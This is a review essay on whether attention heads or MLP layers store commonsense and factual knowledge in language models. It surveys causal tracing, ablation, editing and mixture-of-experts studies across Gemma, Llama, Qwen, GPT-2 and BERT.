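When Gemma-2-9B has to apply its knowledge to a question and write out its reasoning, its attention heads look far more important than the masks of Elhelo and colleagues suggest. In *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that removing just ten heads made key words in the model's answers much less likely. These heads might hold some of the knowledge or only carry it from one word to another.

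### From the question to the answer

Wang and colleagues tested Gemma2-9B (42 layers) and Llama2-7B (32 layers) on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. CommonsenseQA covers everyday concepts, and SocialIQA asks about people, for example, how Remy feels after a good talk with Aubrey. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps, such as whether Harry Potter can book a flight on Asiana Airlines. Gemma2-9B wrote that Harry Potter is a fictional character, that fictional characters cannot book flights, and that the answer is therefore no.

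The researchers worked backwards from an answer to find the words it depends on. They had GPT-4 change three or four words of the text so that the model would predict something else. They then ran the model on the original text, replaced one head's output at a time with its output from the changed text, and picked the five heads with the largest effect on the prediction. The words these heads attended to most became the next starting points. For the Harry Potter question, the path ran from "no" through "cannot" and "Thus" to "fictional", and then to "Harry Potter" and the end of the question.

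At each of these words, they converted the attention and MLP outputs into rankings of tokens. They describe three stages, shown here for StrategyQA in Gemma2-9B:

| Stage | Attention layers | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the subject ("Harry Potter") | Heads in layers 29 and 39 promote properties such as "wizard" | Layers 7 and 32 add related properties |
| Writing the property ("fictional") | Heads bring back several properties from the subject and the end of the question | Layers rank "fictional" first, most clearly in layer 37 |
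| Writing the answer ("no") | Heads gather the conclusion from earlier words and clearly favour "no" at layer 34 | Layers 37 and 38 raise its probability further |

The roles of attention and MLP layers differ most clearly in the second stage. Attention outputs contained "fictional" and competing words such as "wizard" to a similar degree, while MLP outputs contained "fictional" more strongly in almost every layer. In Llama2-7B, MLP layers 6 to 8 added the properties at the subject, and attention in layers 20 to 26 carried them to the end of the question.

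Removing the ten most important heads lowered the probability of the chosen property or the right answer by 30% to 60%, while removing ten random heads lowered it by at most 2%. Removing the MLP in layer 37 lowered the probability of the chosen property by 42%, and removing the one in layer 20 of Llama2-7B lowered it by 52%. Both the heads and the MLPs are evidently necessary, but Wang and colleagues don't report the effect of removing other MLP layers, so the MLP figures may partly reflect general damage to the model.

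Their way of choosing heads may also have missed some that retrieve knowledge. They scored each head by its effect on

p(chosen word) / sum of p over the ten most likely words

Suppose "fictional" has a probability of 0.30 and the ten most likely words have a combined probability of 0.60, a ratio of 0.50. If removing a head halves all ten probabilities, the ratio is still 0.50 and the head looks irrelevant. But removing a head that retrieves everything the model knows about Harry Potter would have this same effect. The ten heads in the removal test are therefore more likely to help select "fictional" over "wizard", a role the three-stage account assigns mainly to MLP layers.

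### Knowledge that the model has but does not select

Wang and colleagues also examined 167 questions from StrategyQA that Gemma2-9B got wrong. In 74% of them, the model had recalled a wrong or irrelevant property. For example, when asked whether Persephone could advise a landscape architect, it described her as the goddess of the underworld, although her connection with vegetation was more relevant. The right property was usually among the model's five most likely words, which suggests that it had the knowledge but ranked it too low.

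Fine-tuning only the 32 most important heads and one MLP layer raised Gemma2-9B's accuracy on StrategyQA from 70.7% to 80.3%, compared with 79.0% after fine-tuning all the weights. On WinoGrande, which was not used for training, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 65.2% with the selected components and fell to 60.3% with full fine-tuning. This is useful for training, but the experiments didn't include fine-tuning an equally small set of random components, which might also have preserved the model's other abilities. The transfer was less consistent in Llama2-7B, where the selective method raised accuracy on WinoGrande but lowered it on CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA by more than four points each.

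In another experiment, they added a vector for the relevant knowledge to the hidden state and corrected 93% of the failures. However, they chose the vectors using the known right answers, and pushing the model towards "spring" would help it answer the Persephone question wherever the original problem lay.

Most of this evidence concerns encyclopedic facts, because StrategyQA's questions are mainly about named entities. In the Harry Potter example, the researchers traced the fact that Harry Potter is fictional, not the everyday knowledge that fictional characters can't book flights. The first stage was much less prominent on CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, which are closer to everyday knowledge. Wang and colleagues think this is because the prompt already contains the possible answers.

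### When the prompt contains the answer

The important heads for those two datasets attended mainly to the answer options. When a question asks what strikes an artist who suddenly begins to paint, a head can promote "inspiration" by copying it from the options, without storing any knowledge about artists. Some part of the model must still favour "inspiration" over "sadness", but it could be an MLP layer or an earlier attention layer.

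Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) show in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* how much attention contributes to answering multiple-choice questions, regardless of their content. They compared HellaSwag with a simple task in which the model is told that corn is yellow and must then choose the colour of corn from four colours labelled A to D. This task requires no everyday knowledge, because the model only has to match "yellow" to its letter.

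One study ran the same question twice with the correct option in different places, then swapped hidden states at the last token position from one run into the other. In the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct, the swap after layer 24 had the decisive effect on which letter the model chose in both tasks. In such layers, attention was mainly responsible, rather than the MLP, and a few later heads then raised the letter's probability. A head that matters for HellaSwag may therefore just be helping the model name its choice.

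### Heads that respond to stew and heads that respond to tables

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested everyday reasoning more directly by asking 142 people and 46 language models to choose between two completions of short scenarios, such as whether a glass breaks when someone bumps a lamp. People chose correctly 71% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 did better, at 90% and 87%, but their errors were less like people's. Gemma-4-12B scored only 61%, but its responses best matched which questions people found easy or difficult.

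One scenario begins, "The stew is on the table. Ali turns on the stove." The stew should get colder, because it isn't on the stove. Fewer than 1% of people chose this answer, but 79% did when coffee replaced the stew. The correct answer depends on where the food is, but people seem to respond to what usually happens to stew near a stove. The choice of object affected models' answers similarly.

To find out which heads were responsible, Studdiford and Lupyan made two kinds of changes to each scenario. A content change replaces a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as stew with coffee. An abstraction change alters a relation that should affect it, such as "on the table" to "on the stove". With three changes of each kind per scenario, they had 2,730 pairs of prompts. For every pair, they replaced one head's output on the original prompt with its output on the changed one, and measured

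change = D(original) − D(with the head's output replaced)

where D is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one.

Suppose D is 2 for coffee on the table, so the model correctly predicts "colder". Replacing one head's output with its output for stew lowers D to −1, and the model now predicts "warmer". Replacing it with the output for coffee on the stove lowers D only to 1.5. This head is content-sensitive because its content score (3) exceeds its abstraction score (0.5). A head with the opposite scores would be abstraction-sensitive. The final scores are averages over all the scenarios.

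In Gemma-4-12B, content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers than abstraction-sensitive heads, and their outputs predicted human accuracy better. Studdiford and Lupyan set growing numbers of heads to zero and measured how well the model's preferences still correlated with human accuracy. They estimated by regression that the correlation was about 0.20 lower after removing content-sensitive heads than after removing abstraction-sensitive heads, and 0.21 lower than after removing random heads. Across 15 models, the differences were 0.14 and 0.12, respectively.

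These results are good evidence that attention heads help to produce human-like responses to particular objects, but agreeing with people is not the same as having everyday knowledge. People were almost always wrong about the stew, so a model could agree with them less because it had improved. In another regression, removing content-sensitive heads from Gemma-4-12B weakened its preference for right answers less than removing random heads did. Across the 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads weakened that preference more than removing random ones.

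The tests also cover only part of what people usually mean by common sense. Six of the 11 scenario categories are about directions, for example whether a painting to the north of Ali is still to the north after Ali turns around. Keeping track of directions is harder here than knowing about paintings.

Studdiford and Lupyan didn't test MLP layers, so they can't say whether attention matters more than MLPs for these responses. They estimated each head's effect from what it adds directly to the scores of the two answers. They found that these estimates agreed well with the effects of removing single heads, but the method can underestimate the effect of a head that works by passing information to a later MLP. In the stew example, an early MLP might add "cooked on a stove" at "stew", and the content-sensitive head might only carry that information to the end of the prompt.

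### Reasoning with letters and with everyday statements

If an attention head does the same job when the prompt has no everyday content, that job can't be to supply everyday knowledge. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for such heads in GPT-2 Medium with prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The model tends at first to repeat the first premise and answer "B". A head in layer 11 suppresses the repeated "B", and mover heads bring the remaining information to the last position, where the model answers "C".

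The same circuit was still necessary when everyday terms replaced the letters, as in an argument that all men are mortal because all humans are. Additional heads also contributed, which the researchers describe as encoding commonsense knowledge. Some of these heads may instead handle ordinary words, which differ from single capital letters in many ways besides their meaning. Repeating the experiment with invented words would help distinguish these explanations. The heads used in both cases are clearer evidence, since they show that a good part of what attention does in an everyday argument does not depend on its subject.

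### Attention weights in BERT

The idea that attention contains commonsense knowledge goes back to studies of BERT, which looked mostly at where heads attend. Klein and Nabi (2019), in *Attention Is (not) All You Need for Commonsense Reasoning*, used BERT's attention directly to decide what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, readers use everyday knowledge about size to tell that "it" is the trophy. Their method outperformed earlier systems, though they suggest that such problems may require more than learning from large amounts of text.

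In *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, Cui and colleagues tested whether BERT's attention follows links in ConceptNet. Each CommonsenseQA question contains a concept, such as "bird", that ConceptNet links to the right answer, such as "countryside". For each of BERT's 144 heads, they measured how often the answer attended more to this concept than to any other word in the question. In the best head, this happened for 46.8% of the questions before fine-tuning and 49.2% after, compared with 10.5% for random attention. The average over all heads was 12.4% before fine-tuning and 17.4% after.

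Picking the best of 144 heads makes a high score more likely, and random attention is too easy a baseline. The question writers started from the linked concept, so that concept is often the question's main noun. A head that attends to the main noun of any question would score well without encoding the fact that birds live in the countryside. Heads also seemed to specialize in certain relations, but several of these results come from 20 or fewer questions.

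Comparing the five possible answers to the same question is a better test because the main noun stays the same. For each head in the top layer, Cui and colleagues found the option with the strongest attention to the question's concept. When they trained only an output component, this option matched the model's choice 28.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% by chance. When they fine-tuned the whole model, this rose to 45.9%. Most of the connection between attention and the model's answers therefore came from fine-tuning on the task.

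The researchers also removed attention heads and found that accuracy fell faster when they started with the heads that best picked out the linked concept. But their ranking measure included how strongly attention affects the output, so removing influential heads first would be expected to do more harm whether or not those heads held any knowledge.

### Do heads store everyday knowledge or route it?

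The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) describes heads that recall stored knowledge, including common sense, and add it to the residual stream. This description is reasonable, but it doesn't identify which weights hold the knowledge. Other work assumes where knowledge is stored. For instance, *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) builds its theory on a simplified model in which MLP layers store facts and attention moves information, so its results can't be evidence for that division.

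The best evidence that heads store knowledge comes from encyclopedic facts. In 2023, Geva and colleagues found links between subjects and attributes in the value and output matrices of 150 heads in GPT-2, mostly in layers 24 to 45. The most frequently used heads each encoded hundreds of these links. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) finds that relation heads promote many possible answers whatever the subject. These heads might also hold general knowledge, such as which words are names of sports.

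There is also evidence for routing. Cao and colleagues found that after an edit puts a new answer in an MLP matrix, later attention layers promote that answer. But this shows only that heads can carry information from MLP layers, and the same head could do both jobs for different prompts.

The knowledge might also be in neither the MLP nor the attention layers. In one construction from *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, the input vector for a subject contains all its attributes, and one attention head for each relation selects the relevant attribute without any MLP layer. A removal experiment would make such a head look like a store of knowledge, although the associations are in the input vectors.

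Where a head attends can depend on knowledge. In the sentence about the trophy, a head that attends from "it" to "trophy" rather than "suitcase" may only copy information from that token, but where it attends already reflects which object has to be smaller. That knowledge could be in the head's query and key matrices, or in the hidden states that these matrices compare.

An experiment with "Soil absorbs" could distinguish between several of these possibilities, because "oil" isn't in the prompt. Suppose a head at "absorbs" attends to "Soil" and adds 3 points to the score of "oil". The experimenter could keep the head's attention weights fixed and replace the earlier MLP outputs at "Soil" with those from "Glass", without changing the word vector. If the head then added only 0.5 points, most of its contribution would depend on those MLP outputs. If it still added 2.8, the association would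 probably come from the head's own matrices or the word vector.

A large drop wouldn't prove that the head only copies information, since the MLP layers might supply "porous" and the head might turn this into "oil". The experimenter could therefore check whether "oil" is already readable at "Soil" before the head acts. Letting the attention weights change as well would show whether the MLP outputs also affect where the head attends. Mixing the internal states of soil and glass could disrupt the model in other ways, so the test would need many pairs of materials and a comparison with heads that play no part in the answer.

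## Whether other models and measurements give the same answer

Most of the tracing and editing evidence comes from GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are old models. Researchers have since run similar tests on newer models and tried other kinds of measurement, but almost always with encyclopedic facts. These comparisons therefore don't measure where commonsense knowledge is, but they limit what one may assume about it. For instance, if two model families recall the capital of France in different ways, the result of tracing "Soil absorbs oil" in GPT-2 may not hold for both.

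### Early attention layers in Qwen models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models are Qwen or LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further, so there are three distinct families. The researchers used 100 facts that the models completed correctly and ran three tests at the last token of each fact's subject.

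The first test was ordinary causal tracing, which restores one attention or MLP output at a time. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, early MLP layers had large effects, as in earlier work. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model built on it, early attention layers had large effects.

The second test was severing, or holding a component's output at its corrupted value. For each model, they severed the attention layer and the MLP layer in which the tracing effects were most concentrated. The table gives the resulting fall in the average indirect effect (AIE):

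| Severed layer | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-3.2-1B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | DeepSeek model built on Qwen-2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31.32% | 10.82% | 8.25% | −0.14% |
| MLP | 69.52% | 89.40% | 83.55% | 83.60% |

If the AIE in Qwen were 0.20, severing attention would leave 0.18 and severing the MLP would leave 0.03. This seems to contradict the first test. Choe and colleagues explain that information can take other routes around a blocked attention layer, whereas an MLP layer works on each token separately, so blocking it interrupts the flow of information. They conclude that severing underestimates the role of attention.

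The researchers therefore added a third test, a knockout that sets the attention or MLP outputs to zero in five neighbouring layers. They then measured what share of the model's top 50 tokens resembled words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Knocking out early MLP layers greatly reduced this share in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In the two Qwen-based models, knocking out early attention layers also caused a large drop. The researchers conclude that Qwen models store a substantial part of their factual knowledge in early attention layers.

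A simpler explanation is that early attention in Qwen supplies information about the subject and the MLP layers still do most of the recall. Noise hides which subject the prompt is about. A clean attention output contains information about the subject, because heads at that position attend to the position itself and to the rest of the name, so restoring it gives the later MLP layers the information they need to recall facts about it. This would produce a large effect when attention is restored, a small loss when attention is severed, and a large loss when the MLP is severed, which is the pattern in Qwen. Qwen also does not look unusual in the severing results. Its figures are close to LLaMA's, and GPT-2 XL lost the most from severed attention.

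Choe and colleagues also point out that the attention effects in Qwen have a high Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally a total is spread but not how large it is. Suppose a four-layer model has attention effects of 0.04, 0, 0 and 0, and MLP effects of 0.05 in every layer. The Gini coefficient is 0.75 for attention and 0 for the MLPs, although the MLP effects add up to five times as much.

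The knockout is the best evidence for the researchers' view, but it has the usual weakness of zero ablation. If early attention can't bring "Space" to the position of "Needle", the model can't identify the subject and has little to recall. The researchers repeated their work with 100 one-token subjects, and Qwen's early attention still stood out. But they report only the restoration test for these subjects, and restoring an attention output can reveal the subject even when it is one token long.

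### Exceptions within the families

Models from the same family don't always give the same result. In GPT-2 Large, restoring early attention outputs had a significant effect, unlike in most other GPT models. LLaMA-3.2-3B showed no clear attention effect in the restoration test, but knocking out its early attention layers caused a clear drop. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the early MLP layers mattered most in both tests. One of the larger DeepSeek models built on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

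Choe and colleagues found no cause in the models' designs. Meng and colleagues had suggested that attention might matter more in models with few layers, but two such models, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, showed no clear attention effect. The width of the MLP layers, the number of heads, the type of attention and the size of the vocabulary didn't explain the pattern either. The families also differ in their training data, and this comparison can't separate its effects from those of architecture.

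*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* traced Qwen independently and also found that MLP layers at the subject were the main site of recall. Removing MLP outputs confirmed this. Early attention made a secondary contribution in both Qwen and Dream, a model that started from Qwen's weights. It probably does more at the subject in Qwen than in most GPT models, but there is only weak evidence that it replaces the MLP layers as the main site.

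### Editing attention weights for facts

If attention layers store part of a fact, editing them together with the MLP layers should work better than editing the MLP layers alone. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Balancing Knowledge Updates* with a method called IntAttn-Edit. They first traced 1,000 prompts in Qwen2.5-7B. MLP layers had strong effects in the middle of the model, and attention had strong effects in about layers 1 to 5, at the middle and last tokens of the subject.

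They then added up the effects of all attention layers and all MLP layers, and calculated attention's share:

α = attention total / (attention total + MLP total)

IntAttn-Edit calculates MEMIT-style changes to the second MLP matrix and the attention output matrix WO. It multiplies the MLP change by 1 − α and the attention change by α. It sets α to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B, so by its own measure, MLP layers account for 70% of the effect in Qwen and 90% in Mistral.

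The table compares it with ordinary MEMIT after 500 edits. Edit success is accuracy on the edited facts, and portability is accuracy on related questions that test whether the new fact carries over.

| Model and dataset | Edit success, MEMIT | Edit success, IntAttn-Edit | Portability, MEMIT | Portability, IntAttn-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 91.06 | 92.10 | 54.74 | 56.32 |
| Mistral-7B, ZsRE | 83.58 | 86.15 | 54.22 | 55.42 |
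| Mistral-7B, WikiData counterfact | 72.16 | 77.81 | 43.12 | 45.96 |

Editing attention layers as well as MLP layers helped, but the gains don't match the supposed division of storage between them. Qwen's attention share is three times Mistral's, so it should have gained more. On ZsRE, its edit success rose more than Mistral's with 100 edits but less with 300 and 500. Changing additional matrices may make room for more edits regardless of where the original facts were stored. IntAttn-Edit also weakens the MLP change, so comparing it with MEMIT doesn't isolate the effect of editing attention.

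Liu and colleagues also varied α. Moderate values worked best, and giving attention more weight than that lowered edit success and portability. Huang and colleagues found something similar for everyday inferences, where adding attention edits to a method that already edited the MLP layers gained only 1.8 points. For both kinds of knowledge, editing attention adds a modest benefit to editing MLP layers.

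### Tracing the relation instead of the entity

The answer can also change within one model, depending on which words the experimenter corrupts. Most fact-tracing experiments add noise to the entity, such as "The Space Needle". *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead added noise to the words that express the relation, such as "is in downtown", and traced 1,207 factual statements in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

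Restoring early layers at the relation words had a large effect, as did restoring attention in the middle layers at the last relation word. From these results and the severing experiments, Wei and colleagues conclude that relational knowledge depends on higher MLP layers and middle-to-upper attention layers, and that attention modules encode a significant part of it.

However, the relation often comes at the end of a factual prompt, so the last corrupted word is also the position where the model has to produce its answer. Meng and colleagues had already found strong attention effects at that position when they corrupted the entity. Attention has to move information about the Space Needle there from earlier in the prompt, so its importance at that position is weak evidence that the attention weights store anything about the relation "is in downtown".

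Wei and colleagues also used ROME to edit facts in GPT-2 XL through either the relation or the entity. Relation edits succeeded 99.99% of the time when tested from the relation side, but only 27.92% of the time from the entity side. Entity edits succeeded 99.93% of the time from the entity side and 96.12% of the time from the relation side. Wei and colleagues infer that models store entities and relations separately.

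The poor transfer could instead come from the editing method. The edits by Gupta and colleagues often failed on synonyms of the edited word, and a test that depends on a different key may likewise never trigger the new output. Either way, a trace that corrupts only the entity gives incomplete evidence, especially for plausibility judgments, which depend on the whole event.

### Different neurons for different wordings

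A more detailed version of the MLP account holds that each fact depends on a few "knowledge neurons" in the MLP layers. If so, the same neurons should matter however one phrases the question. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this with several wordings of each fact. For every wording, they identified the neurons with the most influence on the answer and calculated

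consistency = neurons found for at least two wordings / neurons found for any wording

Suppose three wordings each point to four neurons, and the only overlap is one neuron shared by two of them. There are 11 different neurons, so the consistency is 1/11, or 0.09.

In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of the facts fell below the researchers' fixed threshold for consistency under all three methods of finding neurons. The figure was 55% for LLaMA2-7B and 42% for GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold, but even the facts above it in LLaMA3-8B had an average consistency of only 0.16 to 0.19.

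Editing gave similar results. Chen and colleagues tried to erase facts from LLaMA3-8B by setting the neurons for one wording to zero. The erasure hardly carried over to other wordings of the inconsistent facts. Its generalization score was 0.04 for those facts, compared with 0.30 for the consistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all wordings raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also raised perplexity on ordinary text by 105%.

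This is good evidence against a fixed set of neurons for each fact, but weaker evidence against storage in MLP layers, because the neuron may be the wrong unit to study. If an association is spread across a whole matrix, as Meng and colleagues propose, different wordings could draw on different neurons in the same matrix.

Chen and colleagues suggest that attention selects which neurons are used to answer a given question. When they weakened the strongest attention scores, the activity of the relevant neurons fell much more than that of other neurons, and the probability of the answer also fell. Strengthening the same scores had less effect on the answer, which they take as further evidence that attention selects knowledge rather than storing it.

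It's plausible that the attention heads select knowledge, but the experiment can't rule out that they store it. The experiment changed only the attention scores, so it didn't test the heads' value and output matrices. The neurons may also have become less active simply because less information about the question reached them.

### Alternative paths through the layers

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers must process an entity before the model can recall a fact about it. They tested 2,000 facts in each of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German".

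Their protocol first finds where the necessary processing ends. The experimenter takes the hidden states at "Angela Merkel" after some layer and copies them into all later layers, so no later layer can change them. The end point is the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German", which is layer 9 in this example.

The next step is to find out which of the layers up to that point the model can skip. The experimenter runs the same prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English", and records the hidden states. The original word vectors for "Angela Merkel" then go straight into a later layer, while the skipped layers receive the states for Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers weren't needed. The experimenter always takes the longest jump that keeps the answer "German". In the example, jumping to layer 5 produces "English" but jumping to layer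 4 produces "German", so the next jump starts from the output of layer 4. That jump reaches layer 8, and the process repeats until the entity needs no more processing.

Paths ended on average at layer 4.6 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 in Qwen, counting from zero. Excluding the initial word vectors, the average path used about five of the first five or six layers in LLaMA and seven of the first nine in Qwen. In LLaMA, 33.1% of paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 78.6% in Qwen. "Non-contiguous" therefore describes Qwen's paths better than LLaMA's. In both models, recall usually required several early layers.

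When Hochman and colleagues let the search end at any layer, they found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended much later, around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of the facts, joining the start of one path to the end of the other still gave the right answer.

The researchers suggest that this explains why Hase and colleagues found so little connection between tracing and editing. An edit may succeed by changing any step the computation depends on, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. The researchers also call the view that particular MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading".

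Their results support the first point better than the second. The protocol treats each layer as a whole, so it can't separate the contributions of attention and the MLP. A layer on a path may also only convert information into a form that later layers can use, so several paths don't necessarily mean several stored copies of the fact. The researchers acknowledge that it's also unclear whether the model uses the alternative paths in ordinary operation. The lower end of these paths seems fairly stable, though. When the researchers removed the conflicting Bill Gates states from the procedure, the first paths hardly changed, while the alternative paths ended about three layers later.

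The experiment also shows a weakness in traces that restore one state at a time. The state at the end of a path was often not enough by itself. When the researchers gave it to all later layers but used Bill Gates states everywhere before it, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56.1%. Information from the entity had evidently reached later words at earlier layers too.

### Models with many experts in each layer

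Many recent models use a mixture of experts, which replaces the MLP in each layer with a set of smaller MLPs, called experts. A router sends each token to only a few of them. This makes "the MLP layer" a less precise location, since two tokens in the same layer may pass through entirely different experts.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, studied GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. The researchers asked the models hard factual questions in up to 42 languages, such as which species people usually associate with the first stone tools. They looked for experts that the model used more when it answered a question correctly than when it got the same question wrong in another language.

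Switching off these experts, about 20 of roughly 6,000, made the model fail on many questions it had previously answered correctly:

| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The second row is a strong control because removing experts that matter for factual questions in general would have caused many failures there too. This makes the result more specific than those of most removal experiments in ordinary models.

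Still, more than half of the correct answers remained correct. GLM-4.5-Air lost the answer in every language for only 18% of the questions. Bandarkar and colleagues think other experts can often take over. The method also works only for facts that a model recalls in some languages but not others. It was less effective when the model had been right in more than 80% of languages, which suggests that well-known facts are harder to remove. Basic everyday knowledge might be harder still, because a model encounters it in so many forms, but the researchers didn't test this.

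The experts for a given question were spread across the layers. The search left out the first and last five or six layers, so it can't show whether the earliest MLP layers play a role, and it didn't cover attention. In both models, the experts and routers contain about 95% of the parameters, compared with about two thirds for the MLP layers of an ordinary transformer. Even if knowledge were spread evenly across the weights, almost all of it would therefore be in the experts.

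Whether a single expert matters seems to depend on the model. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) first restored the output of a whole set of experts at the end of a factual prompt, then tried to reproduce the effect with one expert. In Qwen3, one expert repeatedly accounted for part of the recovery, while in Mixtral the effect was specific to the set of experts the router had chosen but not to any one of them.

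*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports similar differences after removing the ten experts that models used most for questions about capitals. The score in this test is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. It fell from 0.71 to 0.40 in Qwen 1.5-MoE, from 1.0 to 0.76 in OLMoE, and from 1.0 to 0.93 in Mixtral. For questions about the languages of countries, Qwen 1.5-MoE's score fell only from 0.94 to 0.92, so a model may depend on a few experts for one relation but not for another.

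### Commonsense knowledge in newer models

No study published in 2026 seems to use causal tracing to compare attention and MLP layers on commonsense knowledge in Qwen, Llama or larger models. The clearest causal-tracing results on everyday knowledge still come from plausibility judgments in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. Two studies from 2026 come close, but each leaves out an important part of the comparison.

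*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) compared attention and MLP outputs in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using linear probes trained to recognize how two words are related, for example that a dog is a kind of animal or that "sad" is the opposite of "happy". These relations are partly about word meaning, but they overlap with the everyday category knowledge in ConceptNet.

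The information was easier to read from MLP outputs and the residual stream than from attention outputs. It was spread broadly over the layers, with most of it around the middle. For pairs like "dog" and "animal", accuracy in Llama averaged 66% over all layers and peaked at 75%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options. This agrees with the MLP account in a newer model, but only on where the information can be read. The researchers also changed some internal features, but they measured the effects on the probe's decision rather than on what the model writes.

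Studdiford and Lupyan did measure effects on models' answers, and covered more everyday situations and more models. When they repeated their removal experiment on scenarios that differed only in the object, such as stew or coffee, the result was stronger. Removing content-sensitive heads lowered the correlation with human accuracy by about 0.45 more than removing abstraction-sensitive heads did. But they examined only attention heads, so their work can't show whether MLP layers matter more.

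The results for facts make it risky to fill this gap by assumption. Early attention could turn out to matter more for everyday knowledge in Qwen than in GPT-2, if only because it has to combine the words of an event. The choice of test could also decide the answer, as it did for LLaMA-3.2-3B. The table sets out what each kind of test can establish:

| Test | Question it answers | Typical verdict | Known failure |
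|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Can an observer read the information from the model's internal states? | Both kinds of knowledge are readable over many layers, often more easily from MLP than attention outputs | The model may not use what the probe reads |
| Restoring a clean output | Is this output enough to bring the answer back? | For facts, early or middle MLP layers at the subject, plus early attention in Qwen | A restored attention output may only reveal which word the noise had hidden |
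| Severing | Does the effect of a clean state pass through these layers? | MLP layers, for both facts and plausibility judgments | Information can travel around a severed attention layer |
| Zero ablation and layer removal | Does the model need this component? | Many single attention layers are dispensable on commonsense tests, while removing MLP layers often does more harm | Removal can break basic processing, and the scoring method changes the apparent damage |
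| Weight editing | Can these weights change the answer? | MLP edits work well for both kinds, and attention edits add little | An edit can override knowledge stored elsewhere |
| Masks and circuits | Which small part of the network is necessary or sufficient? | Usually attention and MLP layers together, for both kinds | Very different parts can pass the same test |
| Searching for paths | Which layers must process the entity? | For facts, several early layers, with longer alternatives | It doesn't separate attention from MLP layers |
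| Switching off experts | Does the answer depend on a few experts? | For obscure facts, often, with the experts spread over many layers | Other experts can take over, and attention remains untested |
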